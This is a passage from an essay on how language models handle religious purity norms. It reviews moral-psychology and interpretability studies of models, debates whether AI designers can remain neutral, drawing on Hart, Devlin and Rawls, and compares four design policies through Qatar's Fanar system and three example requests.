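Psychologists also measure moral foundations with vignettes, short descriptions of acts that each violate one foundation. The set includes breaches of social norms for comparison. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' ratings of these acts with people's. On average, models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Most models rated breaches of social norms at about zero, but Meta's models and xAI's Grok models rated them at least as harshly as people did.

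Despite these differences, models ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people. So they probably considered sanctity violations worse than bad manners. If so, they gave purity less weight than people do but did not treat it as etiquette.

*MM-MoralBench* (2024), a picture-based test, gives the charge more support. Most models did worst on sanctity, whereas people in the comparison sample had rated sanctity violations the most serious, and 89 percent had judged them morally wrong. Models often classified scenes about loyalty, authority and sanctity as acceptable or as outside morality, the same error that Shweder and Haidt attribute to psychologists.

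Models also tended to describe violations of other foundations as matters of care or fairness. These answers are scored as mistakes because the benchmark's correct answers come from moral foundations theory. Gray and Schein, whose theory is based on harm, might consider them reasonable. Some of the poor results may also be due to models misreading the pictures.

A model's apparent concern for purity can change with the language of the question. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied 13 open models in several languages, using the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire among other tests. In Hindi, the models' sanctity scores rose noticeably relative to their scores on the other foundations. This does not by itself show that a model answers more like a Hindu when someone writes to it in Hindi.

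Farid and colleagues warn that a model's questionnaire scores may depend on the wording of the prompt and need not reflect stable values. They also note that the figure showing these scores and their description of it are still based on an earlier set of languages and have not yet been updated.

Their other results give further reason for doubt. One Qwen model's reasoning generally used fewer words associated with sanctity in Hindi than in other languages. On dilemmas that Hindi speakers had also judged, the models' choices were not significantly related to those speakers' concern for purity or any other moral foundation. The models also matched people's judgments less closely in Hindi than in English, scoring 0.32 in Hindi and 0.75 in English on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

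The Qwen model appealed most to duties and rules in Hindi, but reasoned mainly about consequences in the other five languages. It almost never appealed to God's commands in any language, including Arabic, though many believers would give that reason first.

### Whether the tests predict behavior

The questionnaire is useful because people who score high on purity usually care about purity in daily life. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of models. They gave 17 models the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire, then asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas, taking those about purity from Reddit advice forums. They used GPT-4o to classify whether each piece of advice favored the moral foundation at stake.

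Models with higher purity scores did not reliably give advice that favored purity. Across all the foundations, the correlations between scores and advice were weakly positive or negative. Models also changed many of their answers when the researchers reversed only the order of the options. They were more consistent when the researchers rephrased statements, with most models about as consistent as people.

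The study used only one kind of advice and had another model judge it, so a different task might show a closer match. But the results give no reason to expect a model with a low purity score to dismiss a user's religious scruples, or one with a high score to respect them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, also concludes that results on moral tests need not imply stable moral beliefs. It cites a study by Simmons in which models adjusted their moral justifications to fit the political identity mentioned in the prompt.

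Models' explanations can be misleading too. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat (2026) gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas and used other models to score their answers by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Regardless of model size or prompt style, most answers scored at the two highest stages, where people appeal to abstract principles. Most human adults reason at the fourth stage, which concerns law and social order. Some models also justified one choice and then made another.

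The models therefore explain their answers in the style that critics call parochial. But Haidt's complaint that Kohlberg's method favors articulate people applies especially to language models. Kasat's results are better evidence of how models talk than of which rules they would apply to what a widow eats.

### Moral and other norms inside a model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Two studies from 2026 looked for something like Turiel's distinction in that activity.

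In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models judge moral matters with the same components they use for etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words. One moral pair is "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child", and one etiquette pair contrasts greeting one's host with avoiding them. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs.

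The researchers gave each of 14 open models the worse phrase of a pair, but replaced one internal component's output with its output for the better phrase. If the verdict improved, that component had helped to produce it. The ten components that most affected moral verdicts accounted for the same share of the effect on the other kinds of norm (a ratio of 1.00, plus or minus about 0.08). The models apparently use much the same components to produce verdicts on theft and on rudeness.

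Yet the models could distinguish the categories. When the models were prompted to complete a sentence about what a phrase was "a matter of," their preferred category matched people's choice 81 to 92 percent of the time. This distinction slightly influenced their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the internal signal for the moral category weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 percent and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

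These results don't show how the models classify purity, because the moral pairs dealt with harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) included purity in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They recorded the internal activity of 14 open models as they processed scenarios about each of Haidt's five original foundations, and compared it with the activity for breaches of social norms, a category based on Turiel's work. The average difference gave a "direction" for each foundation, which they tested on Reddit posts that people had labeled.

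The directions separated moral content from the social norms for all five foundations in all seven models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The separation ranged from slight to moderate and was strongest for sanctity in a Qwen model. Since these models had not yet been taught how to behave, they must have learned a difference between purity and etiquette from ordinary text. Later training strengthened the signal for sanctity in a Mistral model and weakened the signals for all five foundations in the Qwen model. So if a company's finished model treats purity as etiquette, its designers cannot simply say that the model never learned the difference.

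Yu and colleagues also take their results as support for Haidt's view that morality has several foundations, against Gray and Schein's theory that it all comes down to perceived harm. That conclusion claims more than the results show. People use different words when they write about sex, religion and theft, so a model could separate these topics just as it would presumably separate posts about football from posts about cooking. Gray and Schein do not deny that impure acts and violent acts are different topics. To test their theory on a model, researchers would have to remove the model's signal for harm and see whether it still condemned the impure acts.

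A more basic limit of both studies is that they sort norms by subject matter, whereas Turiel's formal tests are for how someone regards a norm, such as whether they think it depends on local custom. A model could represent eating a dead pet as a matter of sanctity and still judge it acceptable wherever it is the custom.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have used Turiel's task to test language models on purity cases. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* comes closest. It presents GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 with taboo but harmless acts of the kind Haidt used to study moral dumbfounding. That method leaves out Turiel's questions about whether an act would still be wrong in another place or if it were permitted.

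Researchers could fill the gap with a fairly simple experiment. They would give a model purity cases alongside the standard stories about hitting and pajamas, and separately vary the place, the authority's permission and the person's religion. The table shows how a model's answers about eating fish would indicate the way it treats the rule.

| How the model treats the rule | Hindu widow in Bhubaneswar | The same widow, if priests allow it | The same widow in Chicago | Methodist widow in Chicago |
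|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral rule for everyone | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Duty of Hindu widows | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Fine |
| Local convention | Wrong | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Overridden everywhere | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |

The second row assumes that priests cannot lift the duty, as the Orthodox Jewish children believed of their own religious rules. The experimenters would also need to ask the model whether the meal harms anyone, and mention souls and spirits in the question. Otherwise they could not distinguish a model that condemned the meal because it accepted the neighbors' beliefs about the dead husband from one that condemned it as impure.

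The findings of Jung and colleagues suggest that researchers should reverse the order of the options, let the model answer in its own words, and compare its verdicts with the advice it gives to widows who accept the rule and to widows who do not. They should also count a refusal, or a neutral description of several views, as a separate result instead of forcing a choice.

A model is also subject to an authority that no child in Turiel's studies had, the company that trained it. Researchers could ask the model whether hitting, or eating the fish, would become acceptable if the company's policy permitted it. If the answer was yes for the fish and no for hitting, the model would be treating the food rule as one that the company has the authority to lift.

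## Whether AI designers can stay neutral about purity norms

A designer could accept much of the argument but reject its conclusion that AI designers take a contestable moral stance. She could say that her company takes no stance on purity, because it enforces a few rules against harm, lets users settle the rest, and leaves it to others to decide whether God forbids pork. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what she means by staying neutral.

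### Neutral reasons and neutral results

Political philosophers have mostly discussed neutrality as a question about the state. A state has neutrality of justification if it can defend its laws without claiming that one view of the good life is better than another. It has neutrality of effect if its laws don't disadvantage any such view. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets has a neutral justification, since everyone has a reason to avoid head injuries, but it is harder on Sikh men who wear turbans than on most other riders.

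Similarly, an AI company might let its model draw cartoons of any religious figure, for reasons unrelated to the merits of any religion. Muslims who object to all pictures of Muhammad would still lose more than Hindus, whose temples are full of images of gods.

No company can build an assistant whose effects are neutral between ways of life. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper about conflicting ideals in responsible AI, cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that any serious political morality helps some ways of life and hinders others. Doing nothing is not neutral either, according to *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). If an assistant refuses to discuss whether a widow may eat fish, it leaves her neighbors' view unchallenged.

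Raz also thought neutrality could be a matter of degree. *Embracing Contradiction* recounts that Fisher and colleagues took up this idea and proposed eight ways to approximate political neutrality in AI. They evaluated these on nine language models with 7,314 political queries. For example, a model can refuse to answer or present several reasonable views, and a variety of models can offer a balance that no single model does. They found trade-offs among usefulness, safety, fairness and users' control.

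The political theorist Patten proposes a different standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires institutions to accommodate rival views equally. An assistant could come close to this with food by planning kosher, halal, Jain and unrestricted meals with equal care. Equal accommodation is much harder when people's wishes about the same object conflict, as when one person wants a joke about a relic and another wants nobody to joke about it.

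Neutrality of justification is more realistic, but a designer still needs a reason to be neutral, and that reason may be controversial. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes Charles Larmore's influential reading of Mill, in which this principle is neutral between ways of life but Mill's defense of it is not, because the defense relies on the value of individuality, which many people dispute. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* suggests that liberals might do best to admit that their neutrality is shallow compared with the values beneath it.

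OpenAI is in a similar position. It leaves most moral questions to users because it respects their autonomy, but some religious people would rank autonomy below obedience to God.

### Hart and Devlin on law and sexual morality

The best defense of the harm-and-rights criterion comes from a British debate about sexual morality. In 1957, the Wolfenden Report, written by a government committee, recommended that private sex between consenting men no longer be a crime. It described a realm of private morality and immorality that is "not the law's business." Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, denied that any such realm existed, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered him. Wall (2023) observes that the debate centered on sexual morality but raised issues that apply far more widely.

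Devlin thought that a society needs a common morality as much as it needs a government, so it may use the law to defend that morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he thought immorality gave the law a reason to intervene, but privacy and liberty could outweigh it. For example, he considered adultery wrong but opposed making it a crime. He also supported decriminalizing homosexuality, though many writers mistakenly remember him as an opponent. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, he publicly joined other senior judges in supporting the change in 1965, two years before Parliament made it.

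Devlin gives little support to believers who think that a purity norm holds everywhere. He wrote that lawmakers must discover "not the true belief but the common belief." On his view, the law could protect either monogamy or polygamy, depending on which one the society was built around. He would therefore have enforced a purity norm only where enough people felt strongly about it, much as a company adapts its model to local custom.

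Hart, in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), defended a modified version of Mill's harm principle. He agreed that every society needs some shared rules, such as limits on violence and requirements of honesty and fair dealing, but the harm principle already covers these. He denied that a society perishes whenever its morality changes. If it did, a change in English attitudes to sex would mean that one society had replaced another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some societies, such as apartheid South Africa, do not deserve to survive unchanged.

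The two men disagreed about what the state may do to people, and neither addressed what would make homosexuality right or wrong. A devout Catholic could have sided with Hart while believing that sex between men is a sin.

An AI designer can likewise use the harm-and-rights criterion only to decide which rules a shared system may impose on everyone, whereas Turiel used it to say which rules are moral. She could then refuse to enforce a ban on pork without calling the ban a convention, because her claim would be about her company's authority, not about pork. This avoids the argument's third premise, since she denies nothing that believers say about their rule.

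### Reasons that everyone could accept

Someone who does not share Mill's enthusiasm for individuality needs another reason to accept this limit. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, offered one in his account of public reason. He thought reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion and the good life. When they decide the most basic questions of law and justice, they should therefore rely on reasons that others could accept without adopting their religion or philosophy.

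Norms about harm and rights do well by this standard. An earlier version of *The Limits of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes to several philosophers the view that harm is bad according to a very wide range of views about the good. A Catholic, a Hindu and an atheist all have reason to want a model that will not help someone poison them. But the Catholic cannot give the atheist a comparable reason to accept a model that will not discuss contraception, unless she can show that contraception causes some harm the atheist recognizes.

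Public reason also helps with the problem of souls, because a designer who follows Rawls need not deny that the widow makes her dead husband's spirit suffer by eating fish. The designer can say that she may not restrict other people's meals because of a belief they have no reason to share, just as a religious judge can keep her faith but leave it out of her verdicts.

This is the strongest case for the criterion, but it does not make the designer neutral in every respect. If the spirit really suffers, she is allowing a harm she could have helped prevent. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that aligning a model requires some way to tell legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. Drawing that line requires deciding what evidence of harm counts, and public reason in effect excludes evidence that only believers accept.

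Defining "harm" also requires moral judgment. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who developed Mill's harm principle in the 1980s, counted a setback to a person's interests as harm only if it was wrongful. Losing a tennis final can be devastating, but it is not harm in this sense because the winner has done nothing wrong. Similarly, a father's grief when his son marries a man counts as harm only if the son wrongs him by marrying, and a designer cannot decide whether he does without a view about what sons owe their fathers.

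The argument's conclusion therefore follows, though the designer's stance is narrower than the critics suggest. A designer who uses the criterion only as a limit is saying that a shared system may not impose purity norms on people who reject them. Someone who believes that God's law binds everyone can reasonably dispute that, even though the designer need not say that the norms are false or trivial.

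### What the word "etiquette" tells a believer

Believers also object to how a system describes their rule. We ordinarily think that a host may waive a rule of etiquette. If an assistant classifies the ban on pork as etiquette, or lists it as a "preference" beside a dislike of cilantro, it suggests that a Muslim may make an exception when the rule is inconvenient. This is a claim about her religion that she rejects, and the company cannot justify making it by appeal to public reason.

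The answer OpenAI approved about a couple who read erotica has the same fault, because it endorses the practice instead of merely declining to impose a norm. A designer who wanted only to limit the company's authority could have the model say that the choice is the couple's and, if their beliefs seem relevant, mention that some religious traditions object.

Careful wording cannot satisfy a believer who wants everyone to follow a purity norm. But enforcing purity norms on everyone also takes a side, and designers would have to choose which norms to enforce. Many Hindus honor images of gods in worship, while Islam forbids worshipping them. A model that refused every request that any tradition condemns could hardly plan a meal or illustrate a holiday card. Enforcing only one tradition's norms would imply that everyone else's matter less.

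The two policies do not burden people equally. A Muslim can keep halal while using a model that gives pork recipes to other people, but a model that refuses pork recipes to everyone is useless to someone who wants one. This is a good reason to favor the permissive policy for private choices such as diet. This reason is weaker when a believer is concerned about what happens to a sacred thing, because she cannot protect it through her own conduct alone.

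### Whether a private assistant resembles a state

Hart and Rawls were writing about governments, which can fine and imprison people. A company whose assistant declines to write a joke does not coerce anyone, and the user can go elsewhere. Rawls did not require churches or private clubs to limit themselves to public reasons, and few people think that a kosher restaurant wrongs its customers by not serving shrimp. By this reasoning, a company may build a Catholic or Muslim assistant and owes users only an honest description of it.

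The comparison with a restaurant weakens when people have no real alternative. OpenAI has described AI as critical national infrastructure, "on a par with electricity." A student in Estonia whose school adopts the local version of ChatGPT cannot easily switch to another assistant. Governments also build assistants. HUMAIN (2025), a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, launched an Arabic chat app advertised as fluent in Islamic "Culture, Values and Heritage."

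A dominant assistant could also influence people without coercing them. *Justice After Identity* warns of "alignment-induced consensus" and treats human preferences as evidence about how to align a model, not as the final standard. If millions of people take advice from one model, its view of sex may come to seem like common sense. Mill feared the pressure of public opinion as well as that of the law, so his concern plausibly extends to such a model.

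The demand for public reasons should therefore grow with a company's power over its users. It applies most strongly to a general assistant that a school or government office requires people to use, and least strongly to one that believers choose because it reflects their faith.

### Four policies

A designer who has to decide what a model does about purity norms can choose among four policies, or combine them:

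- **Custom of the place.** The model follows whatever norm is common where the user is.
- **The user's own commitment.** The model follows the norm that this user accepts.
- **An attributed claim.** The model reports a norm as a moral claim, together with its reasons and the people who hold it.
- **A rule the system upholds.** The model itself applies the norm, whatever the user thinks.

The rule a model upholds need not be religious. A model that told every parent in every country that homosexuality is always acceptable would also be following the last policy, and Claude's survey answers came close to this.

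### An Arabic model that upholds norms

Fanar, sponsored by Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, is the most detailed public example of a model that upholds religious norms. In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report that the platform's main language model has 27 billion parameters and builds on Google's open model Gemma 3. They say that controlling the whole system lets Qatar align it with national values.

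They trained the model partly on pairs of answers, one that fits Arab and Islamic norms and one that conflicts with them, and taught it to prefer the first. They chose the topics of these pairs by studying answers that users had flagged. They also added a separate filter, FanarGuard, which scores each answer from 1 to 5 on harmlessness and on cultural alignment.

The developers' examples show how the two scores can diverge. The filter rated three answers as safe but culturally misaligned:

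- a recipe for Caribbean cake soaked in rum;
- a statement that sex before marriage is a personal choice if both people consent;
- advice that someone whose parents disapprove of their lifestyle may keep a distance from them.

The answer about premarital sex uses nearly the same reasoning as the answer about erotica that OpenAI approved, so the two developers made opposite judgments about that reasoning.

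To train the filter described in *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) listed sensitive topics, including halal food, homosexuality, apostasy, blasphemy laws and male guardianship, and had language models write questions and answers about them. Other models then scored the answers. An answer that balanced conflicting values "without clear deference to regional norms" earned a 3, and one that promoted views against core religious values earned a 1. When these models disagreed about an answer's cultural alignment, the researchers kept the lowest score.

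They told the models that wrote aligned answers not to mention that they were representing Arab and Middle Eastern values, and gave a similar instruction to the models that wrote contrasting Western answers. These answers are training data for the filter, not Fanar's own replies, but they teach the filter to approve answers that present a tradition's view as simply correct instead of attributing it to that tradition.

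Fanar's developers justify this system much as Devlin would have. Fatehkia and colleagues define cultural awareness as conformity to norms widely recognized in Arab societies, and they deliberately leave out differences among those societies. They say that people often experience violations of such norms as harmful or alienating, but they do not claim here that the norms are true. A strict believer might welcome the results and still object that the filter protects God's law because that law is popular.

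Their own data show that this approach leaves a lot out. Three annotators scored 1,448 answers for cultural alignment and agreed only moderately (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of their sharpest disagreements were over debatable questions, such as criticism of religion. Even for Fanar and the Saudi model ALLaM, which were trained on regional norms, the annotators scored about 20 percent of answers below 3, compared with 30 to 37 percent for general-purpose models.

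Fanar partly mixes harm with purity. The judges who scored harmlessness also had to consider respect for Islamic values, and the filter rated a song in the style of the Quran as both unsafe and misaligned, in effect treating an offense against a sacred text as a kind of harm. The platform also checks quotations from the Quran and replaces inaccurate ones with the canonical text. A secular user could welcome that rule too, since it prevents misquotation.

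Fanar-Sadiq, another part of the platform, comes closer to reporting attributed claims. It answers questions about Islam by sending them to specialized tools, including ones for religious rulings, prayer times and inheritance. For a question of law, it separates the ruling from the evidence and links each claim to a source. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) leaves wider coverage of Islam's schools of law to future work, so a user who checks the source of a ruling may still not learn that another school disagrees.

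### Three requests under the four policies

Suppose three people write to an assistant. A Muslim woman in Lyon who keeps halal asks for a week of dinners. A mother writes that her son has just told her he is gay, and that her faith considers sex between men a sin. A cartoonist asks for a picture of a communion wafer in a bowl of dip. Catholics believe the wafer becomes the body of Christ when a priest consecrates it. The table shows what the assistant would do under each policy.

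| Policy | Halal dinners | Mother of a gay son | Comic communion wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom of the place | Plans typical local meals | Gives the advice most neighbors would give | Draws it where people accept such jokes |
| User's own commitment | Follows the standard she keeps | Gives advice consistent with her faith | Draws it if the cartoonist has no objection |
| Attributed claim | Explains the rules and who disputes them | Sets out several views and their reasons | Explains why Catholics may object, and leaves the choice to the user |
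| Rule the system upholds | Plans halal meals for everyone | Applies its own view of homosexuality | Refuses, if its rules protect the wafer |

### Planning the meals

Following local custom works poorly for the woman in Lyon for the same reason it did for the Jain in London. It also works poorly for dissenters who live among believers, such as someone in Doha who no longer keeps halal.

Following her own commitment works best, but the assistant has to learn what she means by halal. Many scholars of the Hanafi school forbid shellfish, while most scholars of the other Sunni schools allow it. If she does not know which view to follow, the assistant can help with an attributed claim that explains the disagreement and who holds each position. If she already knows, she only needs the shopping list.

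Her commitment may change. Suppose she asks for a bacon recipe a month later. An assistant that remembers her diet might refuse, which would hold her to a faith she may have left, or it might say nothing and help her do something she will regret. It could instead tell her the recipe isn't halal and then give it to her. She should be able to turn off such reminders, particularly if a relative set up the account.

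Other people matter little here unless they share the meal. If the woman's roommate wants wine in the sauce, the assistant can suggest making two sauces and let them decide the kitchen rules. A model that applies halal rules to everyone would serve the woman well if its rules on shellfish match hers, but it would refuse the roommate's request. Fanar's filter flags the request for rum cake even though the person asking said nothing about being Muslim.

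### Advising the mother

The mother's request is harder because the norm she accepts would burden her son, who is not part of the conversation and may not share her faith.

An assistant that followed local custom might tell a mother to reject her son in one country and celebrate with him in another. This would fail an accepting mother in a conservative town and a devout mother in a liberal city. It would be most dangerous for a son who lives where rejection is common, because the assistant would add to the pressure on his mother to reject him.

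Following the mother's commitment is better if the assistant separates her beliefs from what she may do to her son. It can help her tell him that she loves him and that her beliefs have not changed. It can also mention believers who interpret their faith differently, if she wants to hear about them. It should not help her lock him in the house or force him into treatment meant to change his sexuality. That limit is based on harm and rights, as Hart would have wanted, and does not require her to give up her belief.

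Some people will think this concedes too much to the mother, because her son may suffer from hearing that she considers his relationships sinful, however gently she says it. Others believe that his soul is at stake and that a loving parent would use more pressure, so they will think it concedes too little. The assistant cannot satisfy both groups, and by refusing to help with coercion it rejects the second group's view of how much his soul matters.

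Attributing a claim to the people who hold it protects dissenters, because the mother learns that people within her own religion disagree and why. But a survey of religious and secular ethics may not help her decide what to say to her son at breakfast. The assistant could give the survey in two sentences and then help her write the first thing she will say to him.

A model that upholds a rule settles the matter for both mother and son. Fanar's example about disapproving parents presents nearly the same conflict from the child's side, and the filter faulted an answer that allowed the child to withdraw. A gay son who asked Fanar whether he could leave home might therefore struggle to get the advice he needs. But the filter's instructions also promote family cohesion, which could support keeping him at home and treating him kindly. A model that upheld full acceptance would protect the son's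 interests better, but a devout mother might stop listening to it, and its advice would then not help him.

### Drawing the wafer

Local custom is least useful as a guide for the cartoon, because a user can make the image in Stockholm and post it where Catholics in Manila will see it within minutes. The cartoonist's own commitment is little better, because it restrains only people who already revere the wafer. The Catholics who mind most are third parties with no say.

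The assistant also cannot easily attach a moral claim to a picture. It can tell the cartoonist what the wafer means to Catholics, which might change the design or the decision, but people who see the picture outside the chat won't see that explanation.

Philosophers who accept the harm principle disagree about offense. Mill did not think the state may restrict people to spare others' feelings, while Feinberg allowed laws against serious offense if nothing else would prevent it effectively. Even under Feinberg's view, Catholics would have a weak claim against a drawing that the cartoonist keeps in a private notebook, though their claim would be stronger if someone projected it onto a church during Mass.

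But the company differs from a state deciding whether to ban a cartoon, because the company's own model would draw the picture. Hart's view protects a cartoonist from the police but does not oblige a printer to print the work. The company can therefore decline without claiming that nobody may mock the wafer. This leaves more room for purity norms than the harm-and-rights criterion seems to allow, although a refusal matters more if the cartoonist has few other tools.

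A company that refuses requests that violate purity norms must still decide which things are sacred and who may joke about them. Fanar's image generator screens requests, rewrites them to fit its cultural constraints and screens the finished picture. Abbas and colleagues designed it for Qatari, Arab and Islamic settings, so it need not protect a Catholic communion wafer as carefully as a Quran. A company that makes a general assistant would find that difference hard to justify to Catholics.

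If an AI company protected every sacred object equally, it would often block requests from believers. A priest may want a funny drawing of a communion wafer for a children's class, and a former altar boy may want one to mock a church that covered up abuse. A rule against all comic images would block both drawings, and a rule that allowed only affectionate jokes would still block the second. The company could instead allow both and, like OpenAI, refuse images that demean Catholics as people.
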